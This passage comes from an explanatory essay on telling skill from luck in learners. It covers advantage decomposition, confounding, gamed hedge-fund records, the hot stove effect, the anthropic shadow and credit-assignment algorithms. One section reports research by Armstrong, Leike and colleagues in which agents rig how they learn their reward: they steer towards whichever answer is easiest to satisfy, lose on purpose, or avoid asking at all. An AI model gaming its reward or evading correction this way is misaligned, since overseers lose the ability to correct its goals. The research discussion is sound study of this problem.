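The identity becomes more useful when a trial has several steps. As before, the boat takes on water in 10% of R's trials, and one in ten of those ends in disaster. Once the boat takes on water, the expected return is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 200 = −19.1. It was −1.01 before that, so taking on water is bad luck worth −18.09. If the captain sails on and gets home, that is good luck worth +20.1, and luck again totals +2.01.

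Suppose the captain can turn back at a certain loss of 5, which the comparison policy never does. Turning back has an advantage of −5 − (−19.1) = +14.1. The final return of −5 is the sum of −0.505 in average value, −0.505 for choosing R, −18.09 for taking on water and +14.1 for turning back. Someone who looked only at results would rank this captain below one who sailed on and came home with a gain of 1. But this captain's choices contributed +13.595, compared with −0.505 for the other captain's.

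All of this assumes that R's 1% disaster rate is known, and the identity does not provide it. A learner that has tried R fifty times without a disaster estimates R's value as 1. It then puts the average value of the coin-tossing policy at 0.5, the contribution of choosing R at +0.5 and luck at zero, so it counts all its good luck as skill. Pan and Schölkopf prove that data determine the three terms uniquely if every possible transition has some chance of appearing in them, but that result concerns averages over unlimited data. Their algorithm for estimating the terms, Off-policy DAE, must also learn the transition probabilities.

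### When conditions influence the choice

The identity also needs a description of the situation that includes whatever connects the choice to the result. Otherwise the recorded average can be wrong, as when the captain makes only a tenth of R's trials in rough seasons and so records 0.598 instead of −1.01.

If the log includes the season, comparing within seasons removes the error. Since S always gives 0, the overall effect of R is the mean of its average rewards in the two seasons, weighted by how common each season is, not by how often the captain used R in it. This gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3.02) = −1.01. Statisticians call this method adjustment. It requires some trials of R in both seasons and assumes that, within a season, nothing else influences both the choice and the result.

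Adjustment also makes the estimate less precise. Out of 1,000 trials of R, only 100 would fall in rough seasons, with about two disasters among them. The adjusted average gives those 100 trials half the weight, so its standard error is about 1.4, which is larger than the effect itself.

If the log omits the season, no calculation can make the adjustment. R's recorded disaster rate of 0.2% could arise because R carries a 2% risk in rough seasons and the captain used R in rough seasons only a tenth of the time. It could also arise because R carries a 0.2% risk in every season and the captain chose without regard to the weather. Both explanations produce the same log, with an average of 0.598, but R is worse than S on average under the first and better under the second.

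Randomising the choice solves the problem without a record of the season. If a coin toss decides between R and S before each trial, rough seasons make up about half of R's trials, and R's average tends towards −1.01. Randomising also prevents bias from every other exogenous factor, including those nobody has thought of. But it does not reduce noise. A single trial of R has a standard deviation of about 20, so R needs roughly 1,570 trials, with about 16 disasters among them, before its average is likely to lie two standard errors below zero.

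The coin must also determine what the captain does. Suppose captains who are told to use R switch to S whenever the season is rough. Every trial that actually uses R then ends well, and R's average is 1. Comparing captains by assignment gives 0.5, since half of those assigned to R gain 1 and the rest get 0. This correctly estimates the effect of the instruction, but that effect depends on the captains' own judgement about the weather, so it doesn't show what would happen if they obeyed.

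### What would have happened otherwise

A perfect experiment determines the average outcome of each action, but it can leave open what a different choice would have done on a particular occasion. Suppose two actions, left and right, each give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Here are two ways this could happen.

| Model | Left pays on | Right pays on | If left has just paid, would right have paid? |
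|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | Heads | Heads | Yes |
| Opposite coins | Heads | Tails | No |

The learner sees only the result of the action it took. Under both models, each action wins on half of its trials, in a random order, however many trials the learner runs and however it chooses between the actions. So no record of these results can favour one model over the other. Yet when the learner wins with left, the choice mattered only under the opposite coins, because right would also have won under the shared coin.

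The same uncertainty affects blame. Suppose a captain chooses between two boats, each with a 1% disaster rate, and the chosen boat sinks. If all disasters come from storms that sink any boat at sea, the other boat would have sunk too, and the choice made no difference. If they come from hidden hull faults that never sink both boats at once, the other boat would have survived, and the choice decided the outcome. The disaster rates are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them whether the choice mattered.

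Averages narrow the range when they differ. If left pays 90% of the time and right 50%, then left pays when right would not between 40% and 50% of the time. After a win with left, the probability that right would have failed is therefore between 0.44 and 0.56. When one action always has the same result, we know what it would have given. S always gives 0, so a captain who loses 200 with R knows that S would have avoided the loss.

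Sometimes an observer can find out what a different action would have done. A lottery publishes its winning numbers, so a player can check whether another ticket would have won. Someone who owns two boats can send both out on the same days and see whether they sink together. But a doctor cannot give one patient two alternative treatments at the same time, and so cannot see what the other treatment would have done.

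Pan and Schölkopf's identity gives the same result for both coin models. Both actions have an advantage of zero, and a win is 0.5 of average value plus 0.5 of luck. The results match because an advantage is an average over nature's moves and does not describe any particular occasion.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) assign credit for a particular occasion by relying on an assumption about what would have happened under a different action. They use structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a noise term. They keep the noise consistent with the record, change the action and recalculate the outcome. They assume that the noise is independent for different situations and actions. In the example above, this amounts to a separate coin for each action, so after a win with left, right would have won with probability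 one half. They state that the assumption restricts only the causal model of the decision process, not the process itself. Records of the process therefore cannot test it.

This does little harm when training a policy. Li and colleagues prove that an agent trained on their credits instead of the original rewards has the same optimal policy. But someone deciding whether a captain's choice caused the loss of a boat would need evidence for the assumption.

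People who agree about the odds can still disagree about what credit should measure. Li and colleagues describe a task whose first action leads to one of two branches. On one branch the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the other a fair coin flip does. If the policy picks its actions at random, both branches are worth 0.5, so the first action has an advantage of zero. A win on the branch without the coin then consists of 0.5 from average value and 0.5 from skill in the last action. Li and colleagues argue that the first action deserves some of the credit for the win, because changing it would have altered the distribution of returns. They divide credit by Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each action adds over all combinations of the others. An advantage measures how much an action raised the expected return when the agent took it, while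 their measure also credits an action for making a later one effective.

### Records that an unskilled manager can copy

So far, the agent has not tried to make its record look better than it is. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) considers investment managers who report their returns but not how they earned them. A fund's excess return is what it earns beyond a benchmark such as government bonds. A manager is unskilled if they have no strategy with a positive average excess return.

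They prove that an unskilled manager can exactly reproduce any sequence of excess returns that never falls below zero, with a probability of at least 1 divided by the total excess growth factor. For excess returns of 10% a year over ten years, that minimum is 1/1.1^10, or about 0.386.

In the proof, the manager holds the benchmark and once a year sells options that each pay one dollar if a certain market event occurs. If each option sells for v dollars, the manager sells 1/(1 − v) of them for each dollar in the fund. The premiums turn each of those dollars into 1 + v/(1 − v) = 1/(1 − v) dollars, exactly enough to pay every option. If the event does not occur, the fund has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − v), which is 1.1 when v is 1/11. If the event does occur, the fund pays out everything it holds.

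Foster and Young show, under a standard model of share prices, that the manager can find options whose price is at least as high as the probability of the event. So the fund survives each year with probability at least 1/1.1, or 10/11, and multiplying this probability over ten years gives the theorem. If the options sell at exactly fair odds, a 10/11 chance of 1.1 and a 1/11 chance of nothing average to 1, so the manager has added no value.

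The record can pass ordinary statistical tests. Foster, Stine and Young invented a fund that held the American share index and raised its return by 2% every six months in this way. According to a standard t-test, a manager without skill would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing such a record. But the t-test assumes that returns are independent and normally distributed, and the whole risk here came from a crash that had not yet happened.

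The test that Foster and colleagues propose makes no such assumption. If a fund's value cannot fall below zero and its average excess return is zero, the chance that its value relative to the benchmark has grown at least twenty-fold by a given date is at most 1 in 20. Rejecting luck at the 5% level therefore requires twenty-fold excess growth, which takes 32 years for a manager who earns an extra 10% a year. Foster and colleagues show that this threshold cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because a mimic can reach any given multiple with a probability of one over that multiple.

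Meanwhile, the mimic earns fees, which under a common contract are 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the excess return. Foster and Young calculate that with a $100 million fund and bonds paying 5%, a manager who mimics the 10% record can expect more than $40 million in fees over ten years. They then examine several reforms.

A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. It has no effect on the mimic, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Requiring the manager to own part of the fund also fails. That part has an expected excess return of zero, so on average the manager loses nothing on it and still collects fees on the rest.

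Postponing the bonus for ten years reduces the mimic's chance of collecting it to 0.386, but the bonus grows in that time, to $43.3 million in Foster and Young's example. They call this the expected bonus, but it is the amount paid if the fund survives. A mimic with no skill can therefore still expect a large bonus, about $16.7 million on average, plus the yearly management fees.

Penalties are the most promising reform, but they deter skilled managers and mimics equally. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. Leaving ordinary interest aside, a skilled manager could have turned that money into $25.9 million by investing it independently, and so will take the contract only for a fee above $15.9 million. A mimic has a 0.386 chance of earning the fee and a 0.614 chance of losing the deposit, and so also breaks even at a fee of $15.9 million. This equality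 assumes that skilled managers could earn their full excess return on the deposit and that mimics care only about their average payoff. Foster and Young defend the second assumption by noting that a cautious mimic could spread the risk over several funds with independent bets.

The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), states the general result that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on the basis of returns alone, even if it takes back earlier bonuses after a loss. Information about a manager's positions and strategy can help separate them. An investor who sees that the fund has sold options can estimate in advance how much it would owe if they paid out, and how probable that is. The problem doesn't depend on dishonesty, because a manager who sincerely believes in a strategy like R and has been lucky with it produces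 the same record as a fraud.

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, are more optimistic about contracts, but they study a different problem. Their managers have real skill but may neglect it to take hidden tail risks that make them look even better. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts that deter this by adjusting payment dates in response to cumulative performance. In their model, the hidden bets lose money on average, whereas Foster and Young's mimic at least breaks even.

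### Paying for evidence about the choice

Economists have a more general account of why information beyond the result is valuable. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an owner who hires an agent and cannot see how much effort the agent makes. The payoff depends on effort and on chance. A fixed wage protects the agent from bad luck but gives no reason to work, while pay that depends on the payoff gives a reason to work but exposes the agent to luck. The best compromise satisfies

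G′(x − s)/U′(s) = λ + μ f_a/f,

where x is the payoff and s is the agent's share of it. G′ and U′ are the values of a little more money to the owner and the agent, and λ and μ are constants. The probability density of the payoff is f, and f_a is the rate at which it changes with effort.

Without the last term, the formula would describe optimal risk sharing. The ratio f_a/f is positive for payoffs that become more likely with more effort and negative for those that become less likely. The agent should therefore receive more than the risk-sharing amount when the payoff suggests more effort, and less when it suggests less effort. What a payoff indicates about effort may have little to do with its size.

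Holmstrom gives the example of a machine repairman whose effort sets the average time before the next breakdown. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a fixed 1/4 and require an effort of 1. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)² for a running time of x, and the repairman chooses an effort of 1/2. A combined measure of the two parties' welfare falls from 0.75 to about 0.56 because the owner has to infer the repairman's effort from a running time that also depends on luck.

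Holmstrom proves that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. Economists call this the informativeness principle. It covers facts that the agent does not influence, as long as they change what the result indicates. Suppose disasters occur at these rates:

| Season | Careful captain | Careless captain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
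| Rough | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Unknown | 1.05% | 2.5% | 2.4 |

A disaster in a calm season is much stronger evidence of carelessness than one in a rough season, even though the season alone is not evidence about the captain. A contract that accounts for the season can therefore penalize a calm-season disaster more heavily, and so give the same incentive for care while making the captain bear less of the weather's risk.

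The same reasoning explains why accident insurance should make the customer pay part of any loss. If care makes accidents of every size less likely, any accident is some evidence that the customer took too little care. Holmstrom shows that in that case the best policy includes a fixed deductible.

He cautions against reading the formula as a judgment of the agent. In the model, the owner can work out from the contract what effort a rational agent will choose, so the owner learns nothing new about that effort from the result. The penalties are meant to influence the agent's choice beforehand. His proof also assumes that considering small changes in effort is enough. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends the analysis to agents who may be tempted by large changes, and gives a new condition for a signal to have value.

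The owner must also know how probable each result is under each level of effort. To judge a captain after a disaster, the owner needs four disaster rates, one for each level of effort in calm and in rough seasons. The lowest rate, for careful captains in calm seasons, is one in a thousand. To show that it is no higher, an owner would need about 3,000 such voyages without a disaster.

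## How a learner's own choices bias its record

The learner that tried R fifty times did so regardless of the results, but few real learners work that way. A captain who has a disaster on the third voyage may switch to S, while one who does well keeps going, so early results affect how many more times R is tried. This biases the record even if the learner writes down every result correctly and nothing outside its control changes.

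### Why bad impressions last

People go back to restaurants they like and avoid those where they ate badly. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses this example to explain why underestimates persist when overestimates get corrected. A diner who overrates a restaurant after a lucky first meal returns and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it after an unlucky meal stays away, so the error remains.

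Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never again sits on one, hot or cold. They showed that the effect turns learners against risky and unfamiliar options, so a person or company can appear to dislike risk simply because they repeat what has worked.

A learner can bias its record without avoiding an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a firm hires fewer graduates from a university that has disappointed it, but still hires some. In Denrell's worked example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and if the average is negative, it draws only one more. It then averages all the payoffs it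 has drawn.

| Average of the first two payoffs | Its mean size | Payoffs in total | Mean of the final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.564 | 12 | +0.094 |
| Negative | −0.564 | 3 | −0.376 |

Ten further payoffs dilute a lucky start much more than one further payoff dilutes an unlucky start. Since both starts are equally likely, the expected final average for an option worth 0 is −0.141. In Denrell's simulation, 58.7% of learners end below zero, close to the exact share of 58.5%.

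Denrell proves that the same thing happens with any distribution of payoffs. If u is the option's true value, the expected final average is

u + Cov(sum of the first payoffs, 1/total number of payoffs).

The covariance is negative whenever a better start leads to a larger sample. The bias shrinks as the samples grow. It also affects learners that give recent payoffs more weight. The result that most learners' final estimates are too low also requires payoffs with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

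Pooling the payoffs removes the bias. Learners with a good start have 12 payoffs averaging 0.094, a total of 1.13, and learners with a bad start have 3 averaging −0.376, a total of −1.13, so the totals cancel. The bias comes from weighting every learner's average equally when some averages are based on four times as many payoffs as others.

A Bayesian learner accounts for its sample size, and Denrell proves that this makes its beliefs correct on average. If the true values of options come from a known prior distribution, the mean belief over all learners equals the prior mean, however they decide when to sample. A rational learner's current belief already includes any change it could predict, so choosing to sample more cannot shift the belief in a predictable direction.

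Yet when the payoffs and the prior are both normal, most Bayesian learners end below the prior mean if a better start leads to a larger sample. With a prior mean of 0 and standard deviations of 1 for both prior and payoffs, 53.4% do so under the same rule of ten more or one more. Learners with low beliefs have small samples, so they stay close to the prior. Learners with high beliefs have large samples and move further from it. A larger group slightly below zero therefore balances a smaller group further above it. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 5, the share below zero rises to 57.7%. (Denrell's text gives 5 as the variance, but a variance of 5 would produce 55.9%.)

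### The option that looks best

The bias goes the other way for the option that a learner picks as best. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the learner measures each one once, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten measurements is about 1.54 on average, so the learner overestimates the option it picks by that amount on average. If it instead averages 100 such measurements of each option, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.1 and the average overestimate falls to about 0.154.

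Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, explain how the two biases fit together. (A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown payoffs.) Sampling an option more when it does well makes its average too low. Choosing an option because its average is high, or stopping when it looks good, makes its average too high. For example, if someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin until the first head and records the share of heads each time, those shares average 69%.

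Both biases can appear with only two options. Suppose each option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. The learner tries each option once, and tries it a second time only if the first reward was +1. The option's average reward is then +1 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 1/2, which gives a mean of −0.25. But the higher of the two options' averages has a mean of +0.19. If the learner next uses the option with the higher average, it will on average have overestimated that option, even though it underestimates the options overall.

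Whether an option's average is biased upwards or downwards depends on the rules for choosing options and stopping. Shin and colleagues simulated two standard algorithms that stop after a fixed 200 trials, and the averages of all three options came out too low. They also studied lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best option, stops when one option has had many more trials than the others combined, and recommends that option. They proved that the recommended option's average is always biased upwards, so someone who adopts that option should expect it to do worse than it did in the test.

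### Before and after the first disaster

When a disaster is rare, the direction of the error depends mostly on whether it has happened yet. Suppose a learner plans fifty trials of R but switches permanently to S after a disaster.

| Learners | Share | Mean of the averages they record for R |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 60.5% | 1 |
| Stopped by a disaster | 39.5% | −19.8 |
| All | 100% | −7.2 |

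R's true value is −1.01. The learners' mean estimate is far too low, as the hot stove effect predicts, but six in ten learners overestimate R. Denrell's result about majorities doesn't apply here because R's payoffs are so lopsided.

If each learner continues until its first disaster, half have had one by trial 69. At that first disaster, the learners' recorded disaster rates average 4.65%, almost five times the true rate, and their average rewards for R have a mean of −8.35. About 63% of learners then underestimate R. The rest overestimate it because their disaster came so late. For 13% of all learners, it came after more than 201 trials, so their average reward for R is still positive.

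These learners can't correct their low estimates of R because they have stopped using it. That does no harm here, since S is better. But suppose the true disaster rate were 0.25%, which would give R an expected reward of about 0.5. A learner that had a disaster on its tenth trial would record an average of −19.1 and permanently give up a good policy.

### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

Now suppose that a disaster drowns the captain. If 1,000 captains set out to make fifty voyages each with R, about 605 survive, and none of their logbooks records a disaster. A reader who sees only those logbooks will conclude that R is safe. If the reader also knows that 1,000 captains set out, they can work out the true risk, which is 1% per voyage because 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605.

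Humanity can observe only a past that it survived, and has no record of similar worlds where no observers survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on traces found on Earth therefore understate the risk of events that could have prevented human existence. These events include asteroid impacts, huge volcanic eruptions, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares.

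In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some past period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among all the histories that leave survivors, the share with a catastrophe is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this share is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%, and the true probability is 5.5 times as high. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

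Ćirković and colleagues apply this reasoning to the argument that particle accelerators must be safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and Moon at higher energies than accelerators produce for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. They reply that nobody could have observed such destruction. They prefer a calculation by Tegmark and Bostrom based on the ages of planets. If catastrophes that sterilise planets were common, observers should expect to find themselves on a planet that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. The calculation puts the rate of one such catastrophe, a collapse of the vacuum of space, below one per billion years.

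Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary. His main example is Jack, who belongs to the nth generation on a planet where an eruption precedes each generation with an unknown probability p. Life survives each eruption with a known probability q. Jack finds traces of k eruptions. The probability of survival through n generations is (1 − p + pq)^n, which is higher when p is low, so survival is evidence for a low p. Given survival, the probability of any particular record with k eruptions is

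(pq)^k (1 − p)^(n−k) / (1 − p + pq)^n.

On its own, this second expression suggests that p is higher than the observed frequency, as Ćirković and colleagues stress. But Jack knows both facts and must multiply the two probabilities. The term (1 − p + pq)^n cancels, leaving p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) times q^k. Since q^k doesn't depend on p, Jack should estimate p exactly as he would estimate the bias of a coin that had landed heads k times in n tosses.

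Suppose Jack finds 10 eruptions in 100 generations, and q is 0.1. Given survival, that record is about 800,000 times as probable if p is 53% as if p is 10%. But surviving 100 generations is about 1.1 × 10^24 times as probable if p is 10%, so the combined evidence overwhelmingly favours 10%.

Thomas also explains why survivorship bias is a misleading comparison. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from their not having died of heart attacks, because the researcher could find such people even if the diet were harmful. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

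Some doubt remains about whether Jack may reason as an outside observer would, since he could not have existed if life had ended. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper opened by Rose (2024), a commenter, Trammell, tested two principles. Under the first, people reason as if they were a random member of all the observers in their world. The second also gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Suppose the risk of extinction after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability, and the world lasts at most two periods. Under both principles, someone alive in the second period should then put a probability of 5/14, or 0.357, on the higher risk, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Another commenter, Finnveden, found that with two planets the first principle gives 0.385. A full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 0.5, and Trammell doubted that anyone holds a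 principle with that result.

Thomas has the better argument. The ratio of 5.5 compares P with the share of surviving histories that contain a catastrophe, but someone who knew P would have nothing to estimate. Anyone else has to revise their estimate of P in light of having survived. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors' records contain too few catastrophes on average. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, agrees, but argues that this gives an individual survivor no reason to adjust an estimate. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, then by the rule of three, 4.5 billion years without sterilisation put the rate below about 0.7 per billion years, close to the limit from planetary ages.

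The same reasoning applies to the captain. Fifty clean trials have a probability of 0.605 whether a disaster would have drowned the captain or only caused a loss of 200, so the estimates in the earlier table of priors stand. But whether disasters are fatal does affect what the captain can learn later. A captain who starts with the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior prefers R after eleven clean trials. If disasters are survivable, the first one will change that captain's mind, but if they are fatal, the captain will never have a reason to reconsider.

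### When actions determine the reward function

In all these cases, the learner's choices affect its evidence about a fixed quantity. Some learners must also find out what they should be trying to achieve, for example by asking a person, and their choices may affect the answer. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analyse an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it.

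In a simple example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever reward function the parent names. Banking is easier, so the banker function will yield a reward of 10 and the doctor function only 1.

| How the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable |
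| Each names a career at random, independently | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father doctor, for certain | Determines the answer | Riggable |

A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so asking reveals those facts without changing them. It is unriggable if the reward function, averaged over everything that could happen, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Similarly, no sampling rule can shift the average belief of Denrell's Bayesian learners. In a riggable process, the agent can shift the average, and it gains by steering towards whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy.

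Armstrong and colleagues show that such an agent may accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because doing so leads to the banker function and yields 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and yields only 1. But asking the father would have been better by 1 under both functions. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, but it can still cheat. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether a chess player is rewarded for a White win or a Black win, and the player can reverse the result. The odds remain even, but the player reverses it every time because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

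The agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the score by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, its reward function was an equal mixture of the doctor function, which rewarded reaching the stethoscope, and one that rewarded reaching the money. It went straight for the money without asking, and scored 4.9 on the mixture but −0.1 on the doctor function.

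Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as going directly to the mother, so that its actual behaviour can't change the answer. An agent trained this way went south and scored 0.9. However, the agent's designers must decide in advance whose answer counts and what qualifies as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable. Designers who rule out rigging may therefore lose the chance to correct a mistake in the reward function before it leads to a disaster.

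### What the remedies cost

A learner can prevent the hot stove effect by fixing the number of trials in advance. Denrell points out that this is often unreasonable, because it means continuing with an option that early trials have shown to be much worse than the alternatives. If 100 learners each complete fifty trials of R, they have 50 disasters on average, compared with about 40 if each stops at its first. If a disaster is fatal, only six in ten learners can complete the plan, and none of their records includes a disaster. A fixed plan also doesn't remove the bias in the estimate for the option that looks best. Removing that bias takes a new set of trials of the chosen option, which exposes the learner to more disasters.

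Denrell and March found that learners who adapt slowly or imprecisely suffer less from the hot stove effect, because they don't drop an option after one bad result. These learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

Many algorithms add an exploration bonus to each option's average. The bonus shrinks as the option gets more trials, so a neglected option eventually becomes attractive again. Shin and colleagues show that the averages are still too low under UCB, the best-known rule of this kind, but the learner goes back and corrects its worst underestimates. With R, those corrections bring very large losses. A standard bonus at the 95% level for payoffs between −200 and 1 is 201 × √(ln 20/(2n)) after n trials, which is still 34.8 after fifty. A learner that knows S is worth 0 would keep using R until the bonus fell to about 1.01, which takes roughly 59,000 trials and 590 disasters.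 Basing the bonus on the variation in the record would make it much smaller, but a record without disasters has no variation, so there would be no bonus until the first disaster.

Modelling the selection rule requires no further trials. Suppose the true values of ten options and the errors in measuring them each have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option then appears to be 2.18 above the average of all options. Shrinking this halfway towards the average gives 1.09, which is correct on average. If all ten options are really equal, the correct estimate is the average itself.

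However, this remedy needs information that the winning record doesn't contain, such as how many options the learner compared or how many captains never came back. It also doesn't help a single learner that has tried R fifty times without a disaster. That learner has no selection to correct for, and it can learn about disasters only from a simulation or from someone else's failures.

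## Simulation experiments on removing luck from the learning signal

In a simulation, a researcher can produce as many disasters as computing resources allow. They can also calculate what each action is really worth, and so check whether a method has removed only luck from the results or some of the skill as well. Most of these experiments study learners whose results are plentiful but very noisy.

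### Crediting an action with what follows it

A policy-gradient learner has a policy with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that set the probability of each action. After a trial, it adjusts them by

update = return after the action × rate at which the log-probability of the action rises with the parameters.

An action followed by a high return becomes more probable. Averaged over many trials, these updates point in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. On a single trial, however, the learner credits an action with everything that came after it, whatever the cause. (A language model that reaches a correct answer by faulty reasoning gets credit for the reasoning in the same way.)

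Suppose a captain chooses between a northern and a southern fishing ground with equal probability. The northern catch is worth 1 and the southern catch is worth nothing. The port also pays a landing bonus of 90 or 110, with equal probability, wherever the boat has been. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of going north, the rate in the formula is +0.5 after a northern trip and −0.5 after a southern one. The average update is 0.5 × 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.25, which correctly favours north. But individual updates range from −55 to +55.5, because the bonus makes up nearly all of the return.

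A learner can reduce this noise by subtracting a number, called a baseline, from the return. If the baseline doesn't depend on the action, the average update stays the same. The baseline is multiplied by +0.5 half the time and by −0.5 the other half, so its effects cancel on average. The same holds for any policy, because the action probabilities sum to one, so raising one lowers the total of the others.

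| Baseline | Possible updates | Standard deviation | Trips until the average update is two standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −55, −45, +45.5, +55.5 | 50.5 | 163,000 |
| Average return (100.5) | −4.75, +5.25 | 5 | 1,600 |
| That day's bonus plus 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Most policy-gradient methods use the average return from the current situation as their baseline. The last row of the table does far better, but it uses the size of the bonus, which the captain learns only after choosing.

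### Baselines that use later events

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the value of later information with a football match. Alice plays badly in a new team but wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. An ordinary learner in Alice's place would make all her actions more likely, including her mistakes. A baseline that included Megan's ability would already be high, so Alice would learn almost nothing about her own play from the win.

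The baseline may use a later event only if, given the situation, that event carries no information about the action. Megan's ability meets this condition because Alice did not cause it. Now suppose a learner chooses between R and S with equal probability and uses a baseline that depends on whether a disaster occurred, which violates the condition. After a disaster, the baseline is −200 and the update is zero, so the learner treats the whole loss as bad luck. On trials without a disaster, R looks better than S by 1. The average update is therefore about +0.249 towards R, when it should be −0.2525.

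A correction factor can remove this bias in some cases. The factor is the action's original probability divided by its probability given the later event. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the corrected update is right on average, though it may be noisier than an update that uses an ordinary baseline. The correction works only if every action remains possible given the event. It fails here because S never leads to a disaster, so the probability of S given a disaster is zero.

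In some applications, researchers have chosen suitable events by hand, such as the opponent's hidden observations in the game StarCraft II. Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA) learns to find such events. One neural network summarises the whole trial, and a second predicts the return from the situation and the summary. This prediction is the baseline. A third network predicts the action from the same inputs, and training penalises any information in the summary that improves that prediction. If the summary is independent of the action, the variance of the difference between return and baseline is never higher than with an ordinary baseline.

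Mesnard and colleagues first tested CCA on a simple guessing task. The learner sees a number between −10 and 10 and must choose the same number. Its reward is the negative squared error plus random noise, and afterwards it receives feedback that mixes the number, its choice and the noise. As the noise increased, the ordinary learner's performance fell sharply while CCA's hardly changed. CCA did somewhat worse with very little noise than with more, because its summary still contained traces of the action, so it attributed some of the action's effect to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

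A second task, Key-to-Door, separates an action from its reward. The agent can pick up a key in one room, and it then collects ten apples in the next. If it has the key, it can then open a door for a reward of 1. In the noisy version, each apple is worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, for a total of 10 or 100. An ordinary learner needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time in this version, and CCA learned to do so much sooner. When apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the task.

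The third test mixed up to six tasks within one episode. The agent chose between two coloured boxes and found out whether it had chosen correctly only after starting other tasks. CCA learned all the tasks in under 500 million steps, while the ordinary learner had learned only those with large rewards after 2 billion.

### Luck as a percentile

A learner can also remove some luck without identifying its source. *Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures luck by where a return falls among all the returns the same action could have produced. A return at the 90th percentile counts as good luck and one at the 10th as bad luck. The baseline is the return at that percentile, averaged over all actions.

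Suppose the captain goes north and earns 111, without learning how large the bonus was. This return is in the top half of what north can give, and the top half for south is 110. The baseline is therefore 110.5 and the difference is +0.5, the same as if the captain had known the bonus. The baseline works even if going south would not have earned 110 that day.

The percentile is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 whichever action the agent picks, so it satisfies the independence condition. Mesnard, Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting a baseline that uses the percentile never leaves the return noisier than subtracting an ordinary baseline, and usually leaves it less noisy. But their baseline is guaranteed to avoid bias only if the percentiles are exact, whereas an ordinary baseline causes no bias even when it is inaccurate.

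A learner has to estimate the percentiles from its record. Quantile Credit Assignment (QCA) estimates them at *m* evenly spaced levels, starting at 1/(2*m*). With fewer than fifty levels, none falls within R's worst 1%. A disaster then gets the same baseline as an ordinary result of R, so the update still includes all of the disaster's bad luck.

A variant, Hindsight QCA, also uses later events to judge how lucky a trial was. For example, a commuter who sees that it rained can infer that any route home would have been slow. Mesnard, Chen and colleagues compared QCA and Hindsight QCA with CCA, with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, and with a "distributional" learner, which estimates the percentiles but uses only their average as its baseline. The last comparison matters because learning a whole distribution can improve a neural network for reasons unrelated to credit assignment.

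| Task | Source of noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
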